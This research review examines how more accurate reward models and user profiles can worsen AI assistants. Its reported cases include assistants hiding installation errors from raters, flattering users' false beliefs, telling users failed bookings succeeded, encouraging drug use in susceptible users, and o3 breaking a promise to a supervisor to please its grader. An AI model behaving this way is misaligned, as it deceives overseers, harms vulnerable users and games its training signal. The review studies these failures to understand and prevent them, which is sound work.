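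Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, report on a Chinese short-video platform that tried to get its users to go to bed. For a week in 2022, it boosted videos of celebrities telling viewers to get some sleep. A randomly chosen group received the boost between 1 and 5 a.m., and it stopped for each user once one of the videos had appeared. In a sample of 200,000 users, this group's late-night use was 14.75% higher than the control group's, and its total use was 2.18% higher. Eight weeks after the campaign, its late-night use was still 3.6% higher.

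Luo and colleagues think the recommender had underestimated some users' interest in celebrities and related entertainment. The reminders prompted reactions that corrected the estimate, and the platform then showed those users more of what kept them watching. If so, the system became more accurate while its link assumption stayed the same, and the campaign had the opposite of its intended effect.

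The evidence for this explanation is indirect. Luo and colleagues infer what the recommender learned from changes in the feed, and some of those changes don't fit their account well. In the eight weeks after the campaign, the share of celebrity entertainment in users' recommendations rose by only 0.6%, while the share of games rose by 3.9%. Luo and colleagues explain the increase in games by noting that games often appeared in celebrity fans' feeds, but people who stay up late may also watch different videos. The main results also measure use rather than satisfaction. Luo and colleagues regard the new feed as a better match for users' tastes, but users who had wanted to go to bed early might not.

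A much larger trial at Netflix had more favourable results. In *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption*, Aridor, Chou and colleagues (2026) followed 8.56 million subscribers for 60 days in 2025. One group kept the old recommender, while the other received every improvement as Netflix released it. The improvements raised viewing time by 0.37%, the number of different titles played by 1.2%, and the number of positive ratings by 0.57%. They also led subscribers to watch fewer of the biggest hits and more titles of moderate popularity, apparently because the system had become better at predicting who would like those titles.

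The share of played titles that received a positive rating fell slightly. Aridor and colleagues suggest that people were watching extra titles they liked a little less than those they would have watched anyway, and conclude that average quality was about the same. This is evidence against the idea that better personalisation usually harms users. Some of the improvements changed how much weight the system gave to plays, viewing time and ratings, so this isn't a pure test of accuracy. A positive rating given just after watching may also not reflect a viewer's regret about staying up too late.

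Other studies have also found benefits from personalisation, though their measures depend heavily on behaviour. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025) uses a statistical model of Netflix viewing to estimate that returning to an older prediction method would reduce engagement by 4%, and ranking by popularity would reduce it by 12%. Both changes would also make viewing less varied. Uğurel and Yabe cite a large field experiment by Donnelly and colleagues, in which personalised rankings produced substantially more consumer surplus than a bestseller list, although some people gained much more than others. Consumer surplus is the value buyers get beyond what they pay. Economists usually estimate it from people's choices, which assumes that the choices reflect what people want.

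*The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (2020) reports a randomised trial at Spotify in which more personalised recommendations increased engagement but narrowed the range of content each person consumed. A narrower range is no loss to people who know what they like, but Kleinberg and colleagues argue that people explore too little, so their past choices understate how much variety they would enjoy. If they are right, a recommender that learned those choices more accurately would give people even less of the variety they were missing.

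## Reward models that predict raters better but train worse language models

A recommender can only choose among existing posts and videos, whereas a chat assistant writes new text. Developers train the assistant with a reward model, which predicts how human raters would judge its answers. Training pushes the assistant towards answers the reward model scores highly, including answers unlike any that raters have seen. A reward model can therefore pass an accuracy test and still train the assistant badly.

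### From ratings to a trained language model

A reward model gives each answer a score, r, and the Bradley-Terry model turns the difference between two scores into a forecast of which answer a rater will choose. Training lowers the average of this loss across all the pairs that raters have compared:

loss = ln(1 + exp(r(rejected answer) − r(chosen answer)))

If the model scores the chosen answer 2 points higher than the rejected one, it gives the rater's choice a probability of 88%, and the loss is 0.13. If it scores the chosen answer 2 points lower, the probability is 12% and the loss is 2.13.

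Developers usually judge the finished reward model by its accuracy, the share of pairs in which it scores the better answer higher. Only the order matters, so a lead of 0.01 counts as much as a lead of 5. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) made the test harder by comparing one right answer with three wrong ones, which lowers the score for guessing from 50% to 25%.

The language model then writes several answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes answers with above-average scores more likely and the others less likely. A penalty limits how far the language model drifts from its original behaviour. A simpler method, best-of-N sampling, generates N answers and shows the user the one with the highest score, without changing the language model.

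### Accuracy is an unreliable guide

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, trained small T5 language models against reward models of varying accuracy. Moderately accurate reward models produced the best results for relevance, factuality and completeness. This is weak evidence, because the results were graded by other reward models that were hardly more accurate than the best ones used in training. On factuality, for example, the grader was 77.8% accurate, and the best reward model used in training was about 77% accurate.

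Malik and colleagues ran larger tests. Across 113 reward models, accuracy on their benchmark correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the answers that best-of-16 sampling selected. In reinforcement learning with 17 reward models, accuracy helped only at the low end, and benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 all led to about equally good language models. Some of the top-scoring reward models barely improved the language model, because developers had built them from a different base model than the language model's or trained them on different prompts. Malik and colleagues conclude that accuracy is necessary for good training but doesn't guarantee it.

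How well a reward model's accuracy predicts training results depends on the benchmark too. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment (2025)* also reports reinforcement learning with 17 reward models. Accuracy on an existing multilingual benchmark explained less than 10% of the variation in results, while accuracy on a benchmark called CARE explained more than 60%.

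Such results could arise because the reward model is a poor training target even though the raters it imitates are right, or because it copies the raters faithfully and they are wrong. Only the second explanation involves a fault in the link assumption, which for chat assistants is that raters choose the better answer.

### Correct rankings that train slowly

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains how a reward model can rank every answer correctly and still be a poor training target. Training works by comparing answers that the language model writes. If they all get nearly the same score, none is far above average, and the language model hardly changes. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed for a given improvement grows at least in proportion to 1 / variance^(1/3), where the variance is that of the answers' scores. Cutting the variance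 by a factor of 1,000 therefore makes the minimum time ten times as long.

An example with three possible answers shows the effect.

| Answer | Probability at the start | True reward | Score from the accurate model | Score from the less accurate model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 30% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Fair | 69.9% | 0.3 | 0.98 | 0 |
| Bad | 0.1% | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

The accurate model ranks all three pairs correctly. The less accurate model puts the bad answer above the fair one, so it gets only two pairs right. Suppose the language model keeps a weight for each answer, and its probabilities are proportional to the exponentials of the weights. Each training step changes a weight by

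probability of the answer × (its score − average score)

With the accurate model the average score is 0.985, so the first step raises the good answer's weight by 0.3 × 0.015 = 0.0045. With the less accurate model the average is 0.3005, so the weight rises by 0.3 × 0.6995 ≈ 0.21. The language model takes nine steps to give the good answer 90% of the time with the less accurate model, and about 400 with the accurate one. Putting the scores on a common scale wouldn't help, because both models already use the full range from 0 to 1. The accurate model uses nearly all of that range to separate the other answers from one that the language model almost never writes.

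However, this example doesn't clearly show better prediction doing harm, because the less accurate model makes the better prediction for the pair that matters most in training. If raters followed the Bradley-Terry formula with the true rewards, they would choose the good answer over the fair one 67% of the time. The less accurate model predicts 73% and the accurate model 50.5%. Accuracy here counts only correct rankings, so it doesn't reflect this difference.

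Razin and colleagues tested the theory on Pythia-2.8B, a language model with 2.8 billion parameters. In place of human raters, they used an existing reward model, ArmoRM, as the true reward. They trained five reward models, varying the share of training pairs that came from Pythia itself. The rest came from UltraFeedback, a public collection of answers. A sixth reward model ranked every pair correctly, but they had deliberately compressed its scores into a narrow range.

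| Reward model | Variance of scores | Accuracy on Pythia's answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% Pythia pairs | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Perfect ranking, squeezed scores | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The perfect ranker raised the true reward much more slowly than less accurate models. After one pass through the training prompts, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with variance, −0.28 with accuracy on Pythia's answers and −0.51 with accuracy on UltraFeedback answers. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94.

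The negative correlations are due in large part to the artificial perfect ranker. Ranking the five learned models by accuracy on Pythia's own answers gives the same order as ranking them by variance. Accuracy on UltraFeedback would have been a misleading guide, since it is highest for the learned model with the lowest variance. The practical lesson from this experiment is to test a reward model on the answers it will have to score.

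Even training on the true reward improved Pythia more slowly at first than training on one of the learned models. With longer training, gains from the learned models levelled off sooner than gains from the true reward, and the true reward could start to fall. High variance in a reward model's scores speeds up training towards whatever gets high scores, so accuracy still matters. In another experiment, with public reward models, the one with the lowest benchmark score had the highest variance. It produced the largest gains by its own scores, but not the largest gains in true reward.

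Best-of-N sampling avoids the problem of slow training because it uses only the order of the scores. Razin and colleagues prove that a reward model that ranks perfectly is always the best choice for best-of-N, which fits the strong correlation that Malik and colleagues found.

### Errors that help

Some errors in a reward model speed up training. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) starts from the same formula for a change in weight. The change depends on an answer's probability as well as its score, so a common answer of middling quality can pull the language model away from a rare but excellent one.

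In one of their simulations, the best answer has a true reward of 1, a mediocre answer has 0.8 and all the others have −1. If the language model starts by giving the best answer 1% of the time and the mediocre one 20% of the time, the average reward is −0.62. The first step raises the best answer's weight by 0.01 × 1.62 = 0.016 and the mediocre answer's by 0.2 × 1.42 = 0.28, more than seventeen times as much. The language model soon gives the mediocre answer nearly every time and hardly ever produces the best one. If the reward model wrongly scores the mediocre answer at −1, that answer's weight falls slightly and training moves directly toward the best answer. Shang and colleagues prove that this error can save an arbitrarily long time if the best answer is rare enough at the start.

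They sort errors by their effect on training:

| Effect | Error in the reward model |
|---|---|
| Harmful | A bad answer scores higher than the best one, so training can end at the bad answer |
| Harmful | A common bad answer gets a middling score, so training stalls there |
| Usually harmless | An answer gets a wrong score that is still below the starting average |
| Usually harmless | A wrong score goes to an answer that the language model almost never writes |
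| Helpful | A common mediocre answer gets a low score |

Training generally lowers the probability of answers that score below average, so how far below they score makes little difference. The exception is the best answer, which training would suppress if it scored below average.

Shang and colleagues used this to design a "harm-aware" accuracy, which does not penalize a wrong ranking if the rejected answers all score below the language model's average for that prompt. They then trained four language models, each with 13 different reward models, and again used ArmoRM as the true reward. Harm-aware accuracy usually predicted the language models' gains better than ordinary accuracy did, but its correlation with those gains stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. Giving less weight to answers that the language model rarely writes brought no consistent improvement. Most of the differences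 between reward models must come from something that neither measure captures.

The mechanism also appears without raters. Shang and colleagues trained a small language model to follow instructions such as beginning with a verb, two at a time. When one instruction was much easier than the other, giving half marks for each sometimes taught the model only the easy one, while rewarding it only for following both instructions taught it both. In other cases, half marks worked better.

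### The right answer for the wrong reason

A reward model may also choose the right answer because of a feature that tends to accompany quality. Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *R-Align*, looked for this in generative reward models, which are language models that write out a reason before giving a verdict. In their example, a user says that a presentation went terribly. The reward model correctly prefers a kind reply to a clinical one, but its reason is that the kind reply has bullet points. Training on such verdicts would teach an assistant to use bullet points.

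Lai and colleagues trained the same language model with each of two reward models, RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B, which were almost equally accurate on RewardBench 2 (88.5% and 87.9%). The reward rose steadily in both runs, but the language model trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on outside tests while the one trained with RRM-32B got much worse. When RRM-32B picked the right answer on RewardBench 2, its reason was wrong 36.7% of the time, compared with 20.1% for Qwen3-14B.

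They also tested training for accuracy alone. Training the smaller Qwen3-8B to give correct verdicts raised its RewardBench 2 accuracy from 82.7% to 89.2%, but the average score of language models trained with it fell from 58.1 to 57.6. This is close to a direct test of the thesis, because the reward model became more accurate while its verdicts were used in the same way as before. The drop is small, though, and the language models got better at chat but worse at mathematics. The same training made the larger Qwen3-14B slightly more accurate, and the score of language models trained with it rose from 59.1 to 59.4.

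When Lai and colleagues rewarded correct verdicts only if the reasons were also sound, the scores rose to 59.7 with the smaller reward model and 61.7 with the larger one. Across their reward models, accuracy correlated with training results at only 0.22 to 0.38, depending on the benchmark, while the share of verdicts with both the right answer and a sound reason correlated with them at 0.92 or higher.

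These correlations come from a few reward models, and Gemini 3 Pro wrote most of the reference reasons and judged whether the other reasons matched them. A written reason may also differ from what produced the verdict. Still, a poor training target explains the results better than mistaken raters do, because the two reward models agreed with the benchmarks' labels about equally often but had opposite effects.

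### Why a small average error is not enough

Developers measure a reward model's error on a sample of ordinary answers, but optimisation selects the answers with the highest scores, and the model may be wrong about those. Suppose a reward model scores every answer correctly except for one in a thousand, which are worthless but get the top score. If developers test the model on random pairs, it will be right at least 99.8% of the time. But best-of-N sampling, which keeps the highest-scoring of N answers, will choose a worthless answer whenever the N answers include one.

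| Answers generated (N) | Chance that the user gets a worthless answer |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 16 | 1.6% |
| 100 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 63% |

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove general versions of this. Let ε be the reward model's typical error (the root of the mean squared error) on the language model's ordinary answers. Let C measure how rarely the language model writes the kind of answer it ought to give. If the ideal answer comes up once in a hundred attempts, C is 100. For any method of choosing answers and any value of C from 16 up to the largest possible, there are a true reward and a reward model for which

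loss in true reward ≥ ¼ × √(C × ε²)

With C = 100 and an error of ε = 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, the method loses at least a quarter of the scale. The same error gives a much weaker guarantee when good answers are rare, because the test sample contains too few of them to show how the reward model scores them.

For best-of-N sampling, the upper limit on the loss has two parts. One shrinks as N grows, because a larger batch is more likely to contain a good answer. The other grows in proportion to √N × ε, because a larger batch is also more likely to contain an answer with a badly inflated score. Huang and colleagues prove that in some cases the loss itself grows at about this rate. In their experiments on school mathematics problems, generating more answers first improved accuracy and then reduced it, while the reward model's scores kept rising.

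Huang and colleagues keep the reward model but change how the system uses its scores. Their method favours high-scoring answers but limits how much more common any answer can become. With scores between 0 and 1 and a typical setting of 0.1 for the parameter that controls caution, the limit is roughly tenfold, so the worthless answers in the example would appear at most about 1% of the time. They prove that with the right setting, the method achieves the best possible guarantee, up to a constant factor, and that generating more answers doesn't weaken it.

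The theorems apply to any gap between the scores and the true reward, whether it comes from fitting the raters badly or from copying their mistakes, so only the experiments can help distinguish the two causes. Razin and colleagues and Shang and colleagues both use a simulated true reward to define which answer is better, so mistaken raters can't explain their results. These results are good evidence that reward models can be poor training targets, but they can't show how often real raters are wrong.

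### Raters who cannot see what the AI did

Raters can be mistaken because they lack information. The user in Dragan's example approved of a restaurant booking without knowing that the assistant had stolen it from someone else. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) analyse such cases mathematically. Their rater sees only part of what happened, forms a belief about the rest, and makes noisy-rational choices based on how good each outcome seems. The reward model is fitted as if the rater saw everything. With unlimited ratings, it learns exactly how good things look to the rater, and training then produces the behaviour that looks best.

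One of their examples is an assistant that installs software and can hide error messages. In a version with invented values, the installation succeeds half the time. When the log is empty, the rater thinks there is a 10% chance that the assistant hid a failure, worth −2, and a 90% chance that it never tried, worth 0. The rater therefore values an empty log at −0.2.

| Outcome | True value | Value as it looks to the rater |
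|---|---|---|
| Success | 3 | 3 |
| Failure with a visible error | −1 | −1 |
| Failure with a hidden error | −2 | −0.2 |

An assistant that leaves errors visible is worth (3 − 1) / 2 = 1 on average, and the rater also values it at 1. An assistant that hides them is worth only 0.5, but the rater values it at 1.4. A reward model that predicts this rater perfectly will therefore train the assistant to hide errors.

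A cruder reward model would do less damage. Suppose it hasn't learned to distinguish an empty log from an error message, and gives both a score of −0.6, halfway between −0.2 and −1. Both kinds of assistant then score (3 − 0.6) / 2 = 1.2, so training doesn't favour hiding errors. More ratings would teach the reward model the difference, and the extra accuracy would make the assistant worse. The link assumption is the same in both cases. If the rater thought an empty log was more likely than not to mean a hidden failure, training with the more accurate model would no longer favour hiding errors.

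Suspicion can cause a different problem, as another of Lang and colleagues' examples shows. A successful installation leaves no message, so a suspicious rater may conclude that the assistant did nothing. Training then favours a long, detailed log that the rater would rather not read. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification, meaning that the assistant gives up real value to avoid looking worse than it is. They use the term deceptive inflation for behaviour that improves the rater's impression by making the rater overestimate the assistant's work more than before. They prove that, if what happened fully determines what the rater sees, an assistant whose behaviour looks best but isn't best must show at least one of these faults when compared with an ideal assistant.

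The theorem is strong, but the paper's own experiments use a simulated rater in these small installation tasks. Lang and colleagues also cite an early case in which human evaluators misread the movements of a simulated robot hand. For language models, they cite two 2024 studies, by Denison and colleagues and by Wen and colleagues, as detailed evidence that training on ratings from people with limited time or information can produce deceptive behaviour. None of this work varied how accurately a reward model predicted its raters, so only the mathematics supports the claim that extra accuracy makes matters worse. Raters can also be wrong about things they can see, for example when they reward flattery.

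Modelling what mistaken raters can see might solve the problem, but fitting their choices more closely won't. Lang and colleagues tried modelling the rater's limited view in four versions of the installation tasks. Ordinary training didn't find the best behaviour in any of them. Training with a reward model that accounted for the limited view found it in three, although Lang and colleagues attribute one of these successes to luck. In the fourth, the assistant still hid errors. A successful installation looks the same to the rater whether or not the assistant was set to hide errors, so no number of ratings can show how the rater would value each case on its own.

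In tasks without this kind of ambiguity, a small enough mistake about the rater's beliefs causes only a small mistake in the inferred values. But developers would still have to know roughly what each rater believes about the parts of the work that the rater can't see. Lang and colleagues suggest letting raters question the assistant about those parts, which would help only if its answers were honest.

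## Assistants that learn what pleases a particular person

A rater who can see everything an assistant did may still choose a wrong answer because it agrees with their views. An AI system is sycophantic when it tells people what they like to hear at the expense of accuracy or their interests. Training on ratings makes approval the target, so an assistant with a better model of what its judge likes can more easily win approval without helping. The judge may be a large group of raters, an automated grader, or a single user, since many assistants now keep notes on the people they talk to.

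### From raters' preferences to flattering answers

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) looked for a cause of sycophancy in people's choices between pairs of answers, which Anthropic had collected to train helpful assistants. They described each pair by 23 features and used a regression to see which features predicted the rater's choice. Matching the user's beliefs and biases was consistently among the most predictive. Raters also tended to prefer truthful answers, so the regression did not show when they would choose agreement over truth.

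Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work this out for users who express a false belief:

1. Raters compare an answer that endorses the belief with one that corrects it. If they prefer the endorsement with probability P, its log-odds are ln(P / (1 − P)), which is positive when P is above one half.
2. A reward model that fits the raters exactly scores the endorsement higher by the same amount. Across many pairs, endorsements get a higher average score precisely when their average log-odds are positive.
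3. Training makes high-scoring answers more common. In the ideal case, the new probability of an answer is proportional to its old probability × exp(β × reward), where β measures how hard the training pushes.

Suppose an assistant initially endorses a user's false claim 20% of the time and corrects it 80% of the time, and raters prefer the endorsement in 60% of comparisons. Three reward models differ only in how well they predict the raters' preferences, and β is 5.

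| Forecast that raters prefer the endorsement | Score advantage of the endorsement | Assistant endorses the claim after training |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 20% |
| 55% | 0.20 | 41% |
| 60% (correct) | 0.41 | 65% |

The perfect predictor produces the most sycophantic assistant. With β = 10, that assistant would endorse the claim 94% of the time, even though the raters only mildly prefer endorsement. If raters instead preferred the correction in 60% of comparisons, a perfect predictor with β = 5 would reduce endorsements to 3%. Whether accuracy helps or harms therefore depends on what the raters favour.

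Endorsements can score lower on average than corrections even if raters prefer them to most corrections. Suppose an assistant has one way of endorsing a claim and ten equally common ways of correcting it. Raters prefer the endorsement to each of nine corrections 55% of the time, but prefer it to the tenth, an excellent explanation, only 5% of the time. The average log-odds of preferring the endorsement are 0.9 × 0.20 − 0.1 × 2.94 = −0.11, so corrections score higher on average.

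Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models favour endorsements, using factual questions on which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the assistant's reply. For each question, public reward models scored 64 endorsements and 64 corrections. Endorsements scored higher on average on roughly 30–40% of the questions. As N grew, best-of-N sampling chose endorsements more often on those questions and less often on the rest. This supports the third step, but it doesn't show that the reward models had learned the preference from raters, because the experiment didn't measure how well they predicted raters' judgements.

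Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever an answer endorses a false belief. In the example, a penalty of 0.41 would bring endorsements back to 20%. They prove that the right penalty prevents the increase while changing the trained assistant as little as possible, but they haven't trained an assistant this way. Developers would also need a reliable detector of such endorsements, and the assistant could learn to exploit the detector's mistakes.

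Raters also seem to favour agreement less strongly than the simplest version of this account implies. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) used an automated grader to measure how strongly answers validated the user in three datasets of human choices. In the Anthropic dataset, the preferred answer was more validating than the other in 35.5% of pairs and less validating in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 percentage points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where users vote on answers to their own prompts, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which sampled raters in five countries.

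The preference was often strongest when the user was right. When the user made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena but −2.3 in Community Alignment. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that raters could have good reasons to favour agreement in a dataset full of valid claims, and a model trained on it could still learn that agreement is good in general. A reward model that learned this would be predicting raters' preferences too crudely, and a more accurate one might make the assistant less sycophantic.

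### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the company's account of what went wrong.

The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, changes to memory, and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial individually. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes that user ratings probably made the shift worse, because they can favour agreeable answers. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

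The update did well in OpenAI's standard tests of model behaviour, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that something was slightly off, but none of OpenAI's pre-release tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

The trial with users could hardly have exposed the problem because it relied on ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. These measures depend on the same link assumption as the new reward signal, that people approve of what is good for them.

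The episode is good evidence that this assumption can fail in a product used by hundreds of millions of people. It is weaker evidence that better prediction makes the failure worse, because OpenAI changed the training target and several other things at once. The company also called its explanation an early assessment and published no measurements of each change's effect.

### Treating susceptible users differently

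Training on user feedback can also make an assistant treat some users worse than others. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that already had safety training. Other language models played the users and rated its replies. The researchers trained it on the best- and worst-rated conversations, collected new ones and repeated the process.

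The experiments used four settings. In one, users told a chatbot therapist about a harmful urge, such as returning to drugs. In the others, users asked for help with a booking that was bound to fail, advice about trying something harmful, or answers to political questions. Within a few rounds of training, the assistant was encouraging drug use, telling users that failed bookings had succeeded, and agreeing with extreme political views.

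At first, every simulated user rewarded such behaviour. Williams and colleagues then made the therapy setting more realistic by having only a small share of users reward it. Background descriptions portrayed these users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the assistant learned to encourage their harmful urges while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It also learned to do this when the descriptions didn't call the susceptible users gullible.

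Suppose 2% of users rate encouragement +1 and sound advice −1, and the other 98% do the reverse. An assistant that can't tell the two groups apart gets an average reward of 0.98 − 0.02 = 0.96 if it always gives sound advice and −0.96 if it always encourages, so it learns to give everyone sound advice. An assistant that can identify the 2% averages 1.00 by encouraging only them. It predicts ratings better, and its entire gain in reward comes from harming those users.

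Attempts to fix the problem had mixed results. Adding ordinary safety examples did little to reduce the harm in the therapy setting, even when they made up 75% of the training data. The researchers also had another language model remove harmful conversations before training. This helped in some settings, but in the booking task the assistant stopped lying and learned to talk users out of booking instead.

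Standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity often missed the harmful behaviour. The assistant trained with 2% susceptible users scored about the same as the original model, and adding safety examples improved scores without removing the harm.

Williams and colleagues found similar behaviour in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters. But they designed the simulated users to reward harm, so the results can't show how many real users would do so. The main experiments varied the share of susceptible users, not what the assistant knew about them, so the evidence for the effect of that knowledge comes mainly from the calculation.

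### Giving the same assistant a profile of the user

Several studies have compared an assistant's answers with and without information about the user. The assistant's training is the same in both cases, so these studies come closest to varying what a system knows about a person while keeping its objective fixed.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues wrote 3,298 messages, each designed to tempt an assistant into agreeing with a particular invented person, and tested 14 models on them. Putting a one-paragraph profile of that person directly before the message increased inappropriate agreement by 7.0 percentage points. A profile of somebody else made little difference, so the increase came from information about the right person rather than just the extra text.

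Every model became more sycophantic, by amounts ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. The increase was smaller when a long conversation about science and mathematics came between the profile and the message. The design may exaggerate the effect, because the researchers wrote each message with the matching person in mind.

In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) collected two weeks of chatbot conversations from 38 students, who sent an average of 90 queries each. They turned each student's conversations into a memory profile. They then asked five models about ten personal conflicts from Reddit in which readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong, and counted an answer as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the writer had done anything wrong.

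| Model | Sycophantic answers without a profile | Change with a profile |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +33 points |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +16 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | not significant |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | not significant |

Better knowledge of the user may not explain these increases. The profile came with an instruction to personalise the answer, and for three of the models, even unrelated conversations increased agreement. Students rated how well two of the models understood their personality, and higher ratings were not associated with more agreement.

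Political explanations gave a different result. Students rated how accurately a model had inferred their political views, on a five-point scale, and how closely its explanations reflected those views, on a four-point scale. Conversation history had no significant effect on its own, but explanations mirrored students' views more closely when the model had inferred those views more accurately. Each extra point of accuracy was associated with 0.20 points more mirroring for Claude Sonnet 4 and 0.12 for GPT 4.1 Mini. This doesn't show that mirroring made the explanations worse, since students might reasonably prefer a policy that fits their politics.

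The effect of a profile also depends on the assistant's role. Kelley and Riedl (2026), in *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, gave nine models profiles of invented users. In debates, the answer with a profile was more open to the user's position than the answer without one in 70% of comparisons. This effect was stronger for users whose profiles suggested they wanted validation. But when users asked for personal advice, the answer with a profile was more accepting of the user's view of the problem in only 27% of comparisons. Profiles had no systematic effect on sycophancy in factual questions.

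The assistant used information about people to challenge them when advising them and to accommodate them when debating them. *GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics* (2026) reports a similar interaction in simulated groups. A profile alone had no meaningful effect on people's opinions, but it strongly amplified the effect of telling the model to be agreeable or disagreeable. A profile seems to make an assistant better at whatever it is already doing.

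### Memories that leave out the correction

Telling an assistant less about the user can also make it more sycophantic. Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026), in *Recalling Too Well*, compared full chat histories with three commercial memory systems, which extract short notes from past conversations. In each simulated conversation, the user expressed a misconception. The model then answered a related question, and the researchers counted how often it abandoned an answer it would otherwise have got right in favour of the one the misconception suggested. The results for GPT-5.2 were:

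| What the model received | Moral questions | Science and medicine questions |
|---|---|---|
| Full chat history | 5.7% | 1.1% |
| Notes from Mem0 | 41.2% | 3.5% |
| Notes from MemOS | 34.3% | 2.6% |
| Notes from Zep | 18.1% | 3.7% |

The full history contains everything in the notes and more, yet it did far less harm. Bensal and colleagues blame how the systems extract notes, which tends to keep the user's claim and drop the assistant's correction. With Mem0, whether the assistant had supported or criticised the misconception made almost no difference on moral questions. But if the user had accepted the criticism, the rate fell from 42.1% to 6.9%.

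When the researchers replaced Mem0's notes with summaries that recorded what both sides had said, sycophancy on moral questions fell from 41.0% to 12.8%. Accuracy on a separate test of remembering facts about users rose from 73.6% to 75.7%. Mem0's notes could also help. When the user had been right, they led models to correct their answers to most of the moral questions they had originally got wrong.

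These results favour a more complete record of the person, but an assistant still has to pick out the parts that matter. *PersistBench* (2026) identifies three kinds of memory that can bias an answer: a user's strong beliefs, preferences tied to their identity, and claims of expertise. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) tests whether assistants ignore a memory, limit its influence, update it or use it, as appropriate.

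### Learning what the grader wants

Developers also use automated graders to score answers during training, and an assistant can learn to please these too. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked a language model to write grading instructions for 20 values such as supportiveness and social harmony. The instructions for supportiveness rewarded answers that "validate their views". The researchers then trained copies of a small Llama model, some with instructions that emphasised a value and others with instructions for its opposite. For all 20 values, emphasising the value led to more inappropriate agreement than emphasising its opposite, with averages of 39.9% and 36.9%. The researchers had chosen values likely to have this effect. When they chose values at random, some increased inappropriate agreement and others reduced it.

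A model that does what its grader rewards is hard to distinguish from one that does what its developers want, because graders usually reward what developers want. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separated the two by changing what a model believed. They trained one copy on thousands of invented memos and articles implying that the grader wanted a behaviour and OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite. They trained a second copy to believe the reverse. If each copy follows the preference its documents attributed to the grader, the model is putting the grader's preferences ahead of the leadership's.

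They applied this to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different stages of a training run that included no safety training. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain tool, but could finish the work only by using it. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
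|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The difference grew from 16 percentage points to 78. On average across 14 coding tests, later versions also sided more with the grader than with users or leadership over harmless matters such as single or double quotation marks. Their choices between users and leadership changed much less. The trend varied by test and was weak or uncertain in some. Højmark and colleagues examined several alternative explanations, including that later versions had absorbed the documents better, and concluded that none adequately accounted for the results.

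The researchers chose what the model believed about the grader, so the experiment doesn't compare accurate beliefs with inaccurate ones. But it suggests that accurate beliefs would be dangerous if the real grader rewarded finishing the task by any means, because a late version of the model that discovered this would break more promises. If the grader rewarded honesty, an equally accurate belief would lead it to keep its promises.

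### Personal knowledge with a better target

Knowing about the user can clearly improve an answer when the right answer depends on the person. This improvement is hard to measure because an evaluator who knows nothing about the user can't tell whether an answer suits them. In *UXBench Pro* (2026), an evaluator without the user's profile preferred the unpersonalised answer in 62.5% of comparisons. With the true profile, the figure for the same answers fell to 54.8%, still a slight preference for unpersonalised answers on average. A scrambled profile produced less than half of this drop, so most of it came from accurate information about the user. Personalisation was most useful when the answer depended on the user and the conversation hadn't yet revealed enough about them.

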